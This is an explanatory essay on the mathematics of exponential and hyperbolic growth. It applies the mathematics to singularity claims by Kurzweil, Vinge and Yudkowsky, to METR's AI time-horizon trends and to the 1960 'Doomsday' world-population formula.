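# Exponential and hyperbolic growth, and whether a growth curve implies a horizon

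## Growth rates, doubling times and the meanings of "horizon"

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, like savings at a fixed rate of compound interest. It grows hyperbolically if each doubling takes less time than the last, always by the same fraction, so that the formula gives an infinite value at a definite date. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to the human population, to gross world product (GWP, the world's total economic output) and, in recent years, to measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect a great change near the date of the infinite value, while others think the date only shows that the formula has been extrapolated too far. The disagreement matters most in debates about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

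People who discuss these curves often speak of a horizon or a singularity ahead. Each word is used for several different claims, and distinguishing those claims requires a few measures of growth.

### Measuring growth

The growth rate of a quantity, written g, is its proportional increase per unit of time. A town of 1,000 people that gains 30 in a year has a growth rate of 3% a year, as does a country of 100 million that gains 3 million.

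The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current pace. For steady growth at rate g, it equals 0.693 divided by g, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. At 3% a year, a quantity doubles in about 23 years. The same rule can be used to estimate the growth rate from a doubling time. Roodman reported in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that world output in 2019 was $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000. A doubling in 19 years means average growth of roughly 3.7% a year.

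A doubling time describes the current pace of growth, which may not continue. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, which gave a doubling time of 33 years. Growth then slowed, so the population took longer than 33 years to double from its 1968 level. The growth rate is now half its peak, and the doubling time is close to 67 years.

Graphs of growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as tall as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. A quantity that doubles every year rises the same distance each year, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. A higher growth rate makes the line steeper. If the growth rate increases over time, the line bends upwards.

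World output has grown much faster than exponentially. Roodman starts the series at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, a rough figure that assumes 4 million people living on $400 a year each. By 2019 output had grown about 46,000-fold, which is between 15 and 16 doublings in some 12,000 years. At a constant exponential rate, each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the latest took 19.

Growth can also follow a logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential and levels off towards a ceiling. In one standard form, the growth rate is g₀(1 − y/K), where y is the present level, K is the ceiling and g₀ is the growth rate far below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 and a g₀ of 10% a year, the quantity grows at 9.9% a year at a level of 10, 5% at 500 and 1% at 900. The yearly gain rises from about 1 at a level of 10 to a peak of 25 at 500, then falls to 9 at 900. The peak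 is at the inflexion point, halfway to the ceiling, where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, applies this equation to knowledge, assuming that the universe holds a finite number of useful facts and that they become harder to find as fewer remain undiscovered.

The early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about the ceiling. Raising the ceiling in the example from 1,000 to 100,000 changes the growth rate at a level of 10 from 9.9% to 9.999%, a difference too small to detect in real data. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its own results. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

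### When the growth rate depends on the level

Most of the debate about explosive growth uses a single family of equations:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The amount y gains per unit of time is proportional to y raised to the power 1 + B. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. The constant s sets the overall pace. B is the feedback exponent, and a 1% rise in y changes the growth rate by about B per cent. Economists call such a number an elasticity.

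Suppose several quantities are all at 100, growing at 2% a year, and differ only in B. Their growth rates at higher levels are as follows.

| Level | B = −0.5 | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 200 | 1.4% | 2% | 2.8% | 4% |
| 400 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 800 | 0.7% | 2% | 5.7% | 16% |

When B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the quantity, and growth is exponential. When B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and growth is hyperbolic. When B is below zero, the growth rate falls as the quantity gets larger, but growth never stops. The equation has no ceiling, so it can't produce an S-curve.

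The equation goes back to a 1960 paper on world population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, retraces their reasoning. Two towns that each grow at 3% a year also grow at 3% when a census counts them as one, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. But people compete for land, which holds growth down as numbers rise, and copy one another's inventions, which pushes it up. When these interactions matter, the growth rate depends on total population, and B expresses their net effect.

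Recent work on AI uses the same form. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), y measures AI capability and one symbol stands for the whole exponent, so an exponent of 1 there corresponds to B = 0 here. The essay stresses that a power of y is one convenient choice among many, and that some conclusions about infinite values depend on this choice.

### Accelerated and accelerating growth

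An exponential grows at a constant rate, though people often call it accelerating because it gets steeper on an ordinary graph. At 3% a year, a quantity gains 3 in a year when it is at 100 and 30 when it is at 1,000. The yearly gain rises while the growth rate stays at 3%, and arguments about explosive growth are about the growth rate.

Growth is accelerated when its rate has moved to a higher level. An economy that goes from 2% growth a year to 10% cuts its doubling time from 35 years to 7, and if the 10% rate holds, every later doubling also takes 7 years. Growth is accelerating when the rate keeps rising, as it does in the last two columns of the table. Exponential growth is neither, because its rate is constant. Someone who expects AI to multiply the economy's growth rate by ten is forecasting accelerated growth, and can do so without believing that the curve reaches infinity at any date.

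The distinction becomes harder to apply over a long enough record. In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials, in which faster modes of growth repeatedly overtake slower ones, each raising the growth rate to a new level. Roodman points out that a cascade of such steps, if it continued, would also end in a singularity. A single step therefore doesn't show whether growth has accelerated once or is still accelerating.

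A rising growth rate also does not guarantee superexponential growth, meaning growth that eventually outruns every exponential. If a quantity's growth rate keeps rising from 2% towards 5% but never reaches it, a quantity growing at a steady 6% will still overtake it. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth is superexponential only if its rate eventually exceeds every fixed level.

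### What people mean by a horizon or a singularity

Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including accelerating change, a limit to prediction and runaway machine intelligence. He also listed infinite progress in finite time, which he said few people, if any, find plausible.

In the narrow mathematical sense, a growth model has a finite-time singularity if the modelled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, called the blow-up date and written t_c. This is a property of an equation, and anyone can check it by hand. Sandberg complains that critics take "singularity" in this sense and, because infinities are unphysical, dismiss claims about technology that never involved an infinity.

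The idea of a runaway comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument describes a feedback loop but doesn't specify how fast it runs. If every round takes a year and makes the machines 10% more capable, capability grows exponentially and doubles about every seven years. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but this was a guess about when the loop would start and doesn't follow from his argument for the explosion.

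Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, treated the runaway as a limit on prediction. He first published the idea in *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and gave it its best-known form a decade later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers, whose trade is extrapolation, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

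Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. But a trend gives a date only if there is a target, in this case the computing power of a human brain, and estimates of that target varied widely. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. A factor of a thousand is about 10 doublings, and a factor of ten billion is about 33. If hardware doubles every two years, the same curve reaches the brain's computing power after 20 years or after 66.

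Vinge's wall does not depend on hyperbolic growth either. He argues that our models will fail because minds cleverer than ours will be making the decisions, which would happen whether intelligence passed the human level slowly or suddenly. Vinge blurred the point by describing an "exponential runaway" in which each advance comes on a shorter time scale than the last. Strictly exponential growth has a constant doubling time.

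The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pulled these strands apart in a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

- **Accelerating Change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and forecasters can date its milestones with fair precision.
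- **Event Horizon.** Minds cleverer than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, nobody can predict anything about that future, since to foresee the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue one would have to play as well as Deep Blue.
- **Intelligence Explosion.** Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop, as Good argued. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

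Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the Event Horizon school by making any prediction about that period. The forecast also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion school by assuming that progress will continue at its old pace once faster minds are doing the work.

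Total unpredictability looks like the weakest of the strong claims, because an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat an amateur. Statisticians use a weaker notion, the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast can reach before its error exceeds a tolerance set in advance.

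METR uses "time horizon" in an unrelated sense, to mean the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI system completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. METR staff introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, METR (2026) gives a central estimate of about 4 hours 49 minutes. That figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work unattended. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. On a chart of AI progress, the METR time horizon is the growing quantity on the vertical axis, whereas a blow-up date is a point on the horizontal axis.

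An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the inflexion point of an S-curve, when technology develops fastest. Yudkowsky asked what made that an interesting point in history, apart from its definition. The same challenge applies to any date read off a curve, and it involves two questions that different kinds of evidence can answer.

One way to test whether a curve's shape alone singles out a date is to remove the numbers from both axes and ask two strangers to mark the special point and give a reason. On an S-curve, they can agree on the halfway mark. If a date that passes this test also marks something in the world, an observer who has never seen the curve should be able to detect a change at or near that date, such as in who does the research or whether output is still rising.

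## Why an exponential curve has no special point

The two strangers would have no basis for agreeing on a point on an exponential curve, because any reason for marking one point applies equally to every other. This can be shown with a little algebra.

### Moving along the curve is the same as changing units

Suppose a quantity y stands at y₀ at time zero and doubles every T years. Its level at time t is

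y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

To view the curve from a moment s years later, replace t with t + s and split the exponent:

y(t + s) = y₀ · 2^((t + s)/T) = 2^(s/T) · y(t)

The factor 2^(s/T) depends on the size of the move but not on t, so the move multiplies every value on the curve by the same number, as a change of units would. If the doubling time is 10 years, a move of 30 years multiplies every value by 8, and switching to a unit 8 times as large restores the original figure for every year.

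Shifting an exponential curve in time has the same effect as changing the units of its vertical axis. The curve therefore has the same shape at every moment, with no point where it suddenly steepens. This property is a form of self-similarity, and exponentials are the only continuous growing curves that have it. For example, no choice of units makes the second half of an S-curve look like the first.

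Changing the units of y doesn't change the doubling time. Keith Duggar, a commenter on Amit Patel's blog amitp (2005), objected to the term "scale-free", which some writers use for exponentials, because the function has a built-in time scale. That time scale is a duration, not a date. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten makes the related point that exponential growth is common and doesn't by itself make a quantity special.

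### The knee of the curve

The best-known claim that an exponential curve has a special point comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that technological change was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and that the trend becomes explosive shortly afterwards. He labelled the knee on a chart with a linear vertical axis.

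A single quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year is enough to test the idea. It can be drawn on three charts, one that stops at year 10, one that stops at year 20, and one that stops at year 20 but has a logarithmic axis. The table gives the height of the line as a share of each chart's full height.

| Year | Level | Ten-year chart | Twenty-year chart | Twenty-year chart, log axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
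| 5 | 32 | 3% | 0.003% | 25% |
| 7 | 128 | 13% | 0.01% | 35% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 15 | 32,768 | off the chart | 3% | 75% |
| 17 | 131,072 | off the chart | 13% | 85% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | off the chart | 100% | 100% |

On the ten-year chart, the line stays near the bottom until about year 7 and then shoots up. On the twenty-year chart, it stays near the bottom until about year 17, and at year 10 it is a thousandth of the way up. On the logarithmic chart, the line is straight. On any ordinary chart that ends at the curve's highest point, the line reaches a tenth of its full height 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge, so the apparent knee is always recent.

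An exponential curve drawn on a page does have a point where it bends most sharply, but the position of that point depends on how the axes are scaled. It lies where the slope on the page is about 0.7, so stretching the vertical axis to twice its height moves it one doubling time earlier.

While reading Kurzweil's book in 2005, Patel objected that exponential curves have no knee. He quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had noticed that replotting the curve five years later moves the knee forward five years. The physicist and forecaster Modis (2012) agrees in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, and adds that the apparent knee moves with the vertical scale.

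The bend also moves in Kurzweil's own writing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he said that the trends behind productivity growth were just beginning their explosive phase. In 2005 he said that technology was beginning to reach the knee. In a 2024 book, quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he wrote that "we are finally getting to the steep part". These statements concern somewhat different trends, but each puts the bend close to the date of writing, as a chart of past data would.

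### Two observers a century apart

Two observers, one in 1900 and one in 2000, measure a quantity that doubles every ten years. Each sets the level in their own year to 100. Each finds that the level was about 3 fifty years earlier and correctly forecasts that it will be 3,200 fifty years later. Both therefore see a flat past and a steep future.

The observer in 1900 sees 1950 as part of the coming explosion, with a level of 3,200, while the observer in 2000 sees it as part of the quiet past, with a level of about 3. The two figures agree once they are converted to the same units, since the level in 2000 is 1,024 times the level in 1900. Either observer would be wrong only if they concluded that the curve turns at their own date.

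Kevin Kelly makes this argument against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. Kelly writes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that a chart drawn in 3006 will also show one approaching. He reproduces graphs by Philip Winston in which extending the curve by ten years flattens the part that had looked vertical and creates a new vertical-looking rise at the edge.

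Kelly also relies on weaker evidence, a chart of major events in which both axes are logarithmic and time runs backwards from the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its straight line to the present day, which made the singularity appear to be happening now. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, correctly called the extension invalid. A logarithmic axis of years before the present never reaches zero, so it cannot show today or any later date. The argument from ordinary charts doesn't depend on this one.

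In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes that the curve of technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He also says that the takeoff has started. A smooth exponential doesn't support that claim, so it has to rest on his other evidence, such as scientists using AI to do AI research faster. If that feedback raises the growth rate, the curve is no longer the same exponential.

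### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory does not depend on the knee. Under his law of accelerating returns, each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces better tools for the next, so progress speeds up. Improvement from any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and levels off. A new method then takes over and continues the broader trend. Kurzweil counted five such methods in computing since the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census.

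The law comes in two versions that describe different curves. In the first, the pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so the accumulated total also follows an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil inferred from this version that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Counting each decade at the pace reached by its end gives 20,460 years, while letting the pace rise continuously gives about 14,800.

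In the second version, called double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil reported that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He derives both versions in the 2005 book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also rises exponentially and speeds up the gain in knowledge, the growth rate rises too. The self-similarity proof does not apply to double-exponential growth. Two observers at different points on such a curve would measure different doubling times and could work out which of them lived later.

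Kurzweil's later data support the first version better than the second. In the introduction to his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. If the doubling time had stayed at one year, the gain would have been 262,000-fold, and a shrinking doubling time would have produced more. By these figures, the growth rate of computing power per dollar did not keep rising.

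His economic predictions did worse. In the 2001 essay he argued that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, and that its underlying growth would continue at a double-exponential rate. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares these claims with the record. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. FAI found no sustained increase in the growth rate. Growth at a steady 2% or 3% is still exponential, so the record counts against a rising growth rate, not against exponential growth.

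Modis argued in 2012 that even the plain exponential was wrong. He found that an S-curve fitted US output about three times better by a standard measure of error, and predicted that growth would slow progressively from 2013. The steady trend that FAI describes also fits poorly with that forecast.

Kurzweil's defence is that official statistics miss most of what information technology provides. A smartphone counts for the few hundred dollars it costs, though it does things that no amount of money could buy in 1965, and many online services count for almost nothing because they are free. FAI takes the idea seriously but notes that if the statistics also miss the benefits of AI, those benefits will not produce the taxable growth that many enthusiasts expect. The defence may explain why measured growth stayed flat, but it does not show that a better measure would have accelerated.

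The economist Barkley Rosser had already pointed out a gap in the theory in a 2005 discussion at Econlib. The number of innovations can double without doubling productivity growth if research has diminishing returns. He noted that patents had multiplied for decades while productivity growth had changed little.

### Dates that come from outside the curve

Kurzweil has a good reply to the objection that exponentials have no turning points. In 2006 he accepted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but gave the internet as a counterexample to the idea that its effects are the same everywhere too. When the internet's predecessor, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. About a decade later, the internet grew from 10 million to 80 million in the same time. This transformed daily life, although the two periods look identical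 on a logarithmic chart.

The date of that transformation depended on the world's population. Unlike a network of 80,000 computers, one of 80 million can reach a noticeable share of six billion people. If the world had held 60 million people, a network growing along the same curve would have reached the same share at a hundredth of the size, between six and seven doublings earlier. The transformation would have come more than six years sooner.

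Another commenter on amitp recalled a French children's riddle that illustrates the effect: if lilies on a pond double every day and cover it in 30 days, on which day do they cover half of it? The answer is day 29. The lilies fill the pond on day 30 because of the pond's size, and nothing about their growth makes that day special. They would fill a pond twice as large on day 31, and one ten times as large early on day 34, because multiplying by ten takes 3.3 doublings.

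The deadline comes earlier if clearing the lilies takes time. If the owner needs a week, work on the original pond has to start by day 23, when the lilies cover less than 1% of it, so an owner who waits until the problem looks serious will be too late. Day 23 is then a real point of no return, but it depends on how long the clearing takes, and an owner who needed only a day could safely wait until day 29.

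A fixed budget works the same way as the pond. In an old story that Kurzweil retells, an emperor promises the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square and twice as many for each square after that. He defaults on square 30 if he has a billion grains and on square 34 if he has ten billion. Kurzweil remarked in 2001 that computing had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings, which put it at the start of the board's second half, but the second half starts there only because a chessboard has 64 squares.

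The general rule is that a quantity at level y₀ reaches a threshold Y after

T × log₂(Y/y₀)

The doubling time T comes from the curve and the starting level y₀ from a measurement, but the threshold Y has to come from somewhere else. Making Y ten times larger lengthens the wait by log₂ 10 (about 3.3) doubling times, whatever the starting level.

In arguments about AI, the threshold is usually some version of human-level performance. METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, was about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives a doubling time of about four months in METR's updated data. The table shows how long it would take to reach three thresholds from that starting point, at that pace and at the slower seven-month pace of the trend from 2019 to early 2025.

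| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 hours (a tenth of a working month) | 1.8 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 5.1 | 20 months | 36 months |
| 1,670 hours (ten working months) | 8.4 | 34 months | 59 months |

Each tenfold increase in the horizon takes 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower. Uncertainty about the starting level matters just as much. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11. At the faster pace, a one-month horizon could therefore be 12 to 26 months away, even if the trend holds perfectly.

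Kurzweil treats this arithmetic as a strength. He dates human-level hardware by estimating how many calculations a brain performs per second, and he argues that even large errors in the estimate hardly matter. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he assumed, the date is delayed by about 9 years. A factor of a million delays it by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by 24. Each further factor of a thousand adds a shorter delay because he assumes double-exponential growth. On a plain exponential that doubles every year, the delays would be 10, 20 and 30 years. At the 16-month doubling time implied by his 2024 figures, they would be about 13, 27 and 40.

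An exponential curve can give a useful date for crossing a vague threshold only if it grows fast. In an economy that grows at 3% a year, for example, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by more than 75 years.

The threshold must also measure what matters. Kurzweil himself says that human-level intelligence requires both hardware equal to the brain and the right software. So when $1,000 first buys as much computation as a brain performs, someone who had never seen the curve might notice no change.

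## Hyperbolic growth and the date it predicts

The formula for a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at a specific date, which can be calculated from the growth rate and the feedback exponent B. The calculation doesn't need an outside threshold, such as the size of a pond or the computing power of a brain.

### Solving the equation

The equation is dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B above zero. The simplest way to solve it is to track y^(−B), which shrinks towards zero as y grows. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

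−B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt = −B · s

The powers of y cancel. This means y^(−B) falls by the same amount, B·s, every year, so it reaches zero at a definite date. As y^(−B) approaches zero, y grows without limit, so that date is the blow-up date t_c.

From a starting level y₀, the fall to zero takes 1/(B·s·y₀^B) years. The growth rate at the start is g = s·y₀^B, which gives a handy rule:

time remaining = 1/(B·g)

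If t₀ is the starting date, the level at any later time t before the blow-up is

y(t) = y₀ · [(t_c − t₀)/(t_c − t)]^(1/B)

If a quantity stands at 100 and initially grows at 3% a year, with B = 1, the time remaining is 1/0.03, or 33.3 years. When B is 1, the level doubles each time the remaining time halves, so successive doublings take 16.7 years, 8.3 years, 4.2 years and so on. The lengths of these infinitely many doublings add up to 33.3 years. With exponential growth at a constant 3%, every doubling takes 23.1 years.

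| Level | Hyperbola: years from start | Hyperbola: growth rate by then | Exponential: years from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| 200 | 16.7 | 6% | 23.1 |
| 400 | 25.0 | 12% | 46.2 |
| 800 | 29.2 | 24% | 69.3 |
| 1,600 | 31.3 | 48% | 92.4 |
| 3,200 | 32.3 | 96% | 115.5 |

For other values of B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Starting from 3% growth with B = 2, the blow-up is 16.7 years away and the first doubling takes 12.5 years. With B = 0.1, the blow-up is 333 years away and the first doubling takes 22.3 years, compared with 23.1 years for exponential growth. A weak feedback is therefore hard to detect early on, but it still leads to a blow-up at a finite date if it never changes.

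### One date for every observer

An observer who measures 3% growth on the curve in the table expects the blow-up in 33.3 years. Another observer, who measures 6% growth 16.7 years later, expects it in 16.7 years, which is the same date. An exponential curve never blows up, so it has no such date.

The two strangers with an unlabelled chart can also agree on the horizon here, which is the vertical line that the curve approaches but never touches. If the chart stops short of that line, they can locate it by measuring a few successive doubling times and adding up the rest of the series.

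Taking logarithms of the solution gives

log y = constant − (1/B) · log(t_c − t)

When the level and the time remaining are both plotted on logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with a slope of −1/B. If B is 1, the level rises tenfold as the time remaining falls from 1,000 years to 100, again from 100 to 10, and again from 10 to one. A chart of the last 1,000 years before the blow-up looks the same as a chart of the last ten, apart from the labels on the axes.

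A hyperbola is therefore self-similar, but in a different way from an exponential. Shifting an exponential in time has the same effect as changing the units of y, while for a hyperbola the same effect comes only from zooming in around the blow-up date, t_c. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that having a blow-up date breaks the exponential's symmetry under shifts in time.

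An analyst must choose t_c before drawing the time-remaining axis, and a slightly wrong choice bends the straight line mainly at its recent end. Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/y against the calendar date instead. When B is 1, this gives a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the date first. If B is unknown, the analyst can plot the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g = B·(t_c − t), which falls by B years every year and also reaches zero at t_c.

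### The doomsday paper

*A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) reports that André de Cailleux noticed in 1951 that a formula of this kind fitted the world's population. Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published the version that became famous in *Science* on 4 November 1960.

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts with a population in paradise, with unlimited food and no predators. If its birth and death rates are constant, it grows exponentially. Outside paradise, crowding increases competition, so biologists usually fit an S-curve, which had worked for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

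The three engineers accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate well and so have to compete. People, they argued, can form coalitions. If everyone is linked closely enough, the whole population acts as one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at warding off hazards and improving living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

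growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

The exponent 1/k is the feedback exponent B. The paper offers this equation tentatively, defends the assumption behind it only as "not absurd", and tests the equation by its fit to the record. The economist Michael Kremer later gave a similar idea an economic basis.

A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The authors discarded figures that seemed to be copies of one another, then used least squares to find the three constants that fitted best:

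N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

k was 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes B almost exactly 1. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, a close fit for a formula with three constants and a record of some 100 generations.

Von Foerster and colleagues were confident about the date too. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula and the evidence of his time to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their accuracy at about 10 years, since they had to extend the curve only 4% beyond the last observation. The 4% is correct in calendar time, but their curve doubles about five times over the whole record and infinitely many times in that last 4%.

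They also ran the formula backwards, for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before any estimated origin of the universe. They warned readers to expect inconsistencies that far back, because the formula's assumption that people communicate becomes less meaningful.

### What was a joke and what was not

The choice of 13 November was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date of 2026.87, given to two decimal places, covers about four days in the middle of that month, including his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out in a Newsweek interview that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the fit alone supported a date between 2021 and 2032 (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

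TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster was using the equation to get attention for the claim that a population growing at an ever faster rate is heading for trouble. This claim is milder than the equation's prediction of an infinite population, which he and his co-authors did not expect. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) likewise treats the doomsday label as tongue-in-cheek.

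Von Foerster and his co-authors were serious about birth control. They agreed with the optimists that food supply would keep up, because technology had kept pace with population through 2,000 years of upheaval and they saw no reason for that to stop within three more generations. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." They wanted society to install a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. TIME mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one method.

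### The replies

In *Science* of 24 March 1961, *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) opened an exchange of four letters and a reply that filled eleven pages, compared with five for the original article. By October, the physicist Keay was telling newspaper readers in New Zealand, in *Future Of The Human Race*, that few population studies had made such an impact.

Critics objected to the outlandish forecast, the lack of a supporting model and the formula's suspicious simplicity, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025). The complaint about the model was partly fair, because the coalition argument gives a reason for the growth rate to rise with population, but not for it to rise in exact proportion. The predicted date depends on that exact proportion.

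The letters reflected a disagreement about method. Demographers project population from fertility and mortality, while the Illinois group treated humanity as one system and modelled only its total. Demographers can account for a fall in family size as soon as it starts, but a formula that contains only the total cannot reflect the fall until it has altered the total.

### Ahead of schedule, then behind

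For a long time, population data seemed to support the engineers. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two later checks in *Science*. James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby reported in 1987 that world population was "still ahead of schedule".

Population was higher than the 1960 formula predicted, but its growth rate had already fallen below the predicted rate. The table compares the formula with averages of published estimates that Taagepera compiled. Each row gives the average growth rate over a decade and the population in the decade's final year, which for the 1950s is 1960.

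| Decade | Growth a year, formula | Growth a year, estimates | Population, formula | Population, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1960s | 1.6% | 1.9% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1990s | 3.1% | 1.3% | 6.9 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 2000s | 4.6% | 1.3% | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion |

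In the 1950s and 1960s the population grew faster than the formula predicted, which put it about 12% above the predicted level. The growth rate then peaked and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s, but the population stayed above the predicted level until the 1990s. This is why accounts of the formula's failure give different dates. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the formula held until the 1990s, which is true of population size. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, who examine the growth rate, put the break at about 1966.

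After that the gap widened quickly. Shendruk notes that the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. It gives 96 billion people for the start of 2025, while the UN's estimate for that year was 8.2 billion, 800 million more than in 2015, according to Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026). That increase averages about 1% a year. The population was still rising at an unremarkable pace when Friday 13 November 2026 passed, and the UN expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports.

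With B = 1, the growth rate has to double whenever the population doubles. The population has grown 2.3-fold since the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, so the rate should have reached nearly 5%, but it has halved instead. People began having smaller families as they became richer and better educated, so more people no longer meant faster growth. Average family size is now close to the level that the proposed peoplo-stat was meant to enforce.

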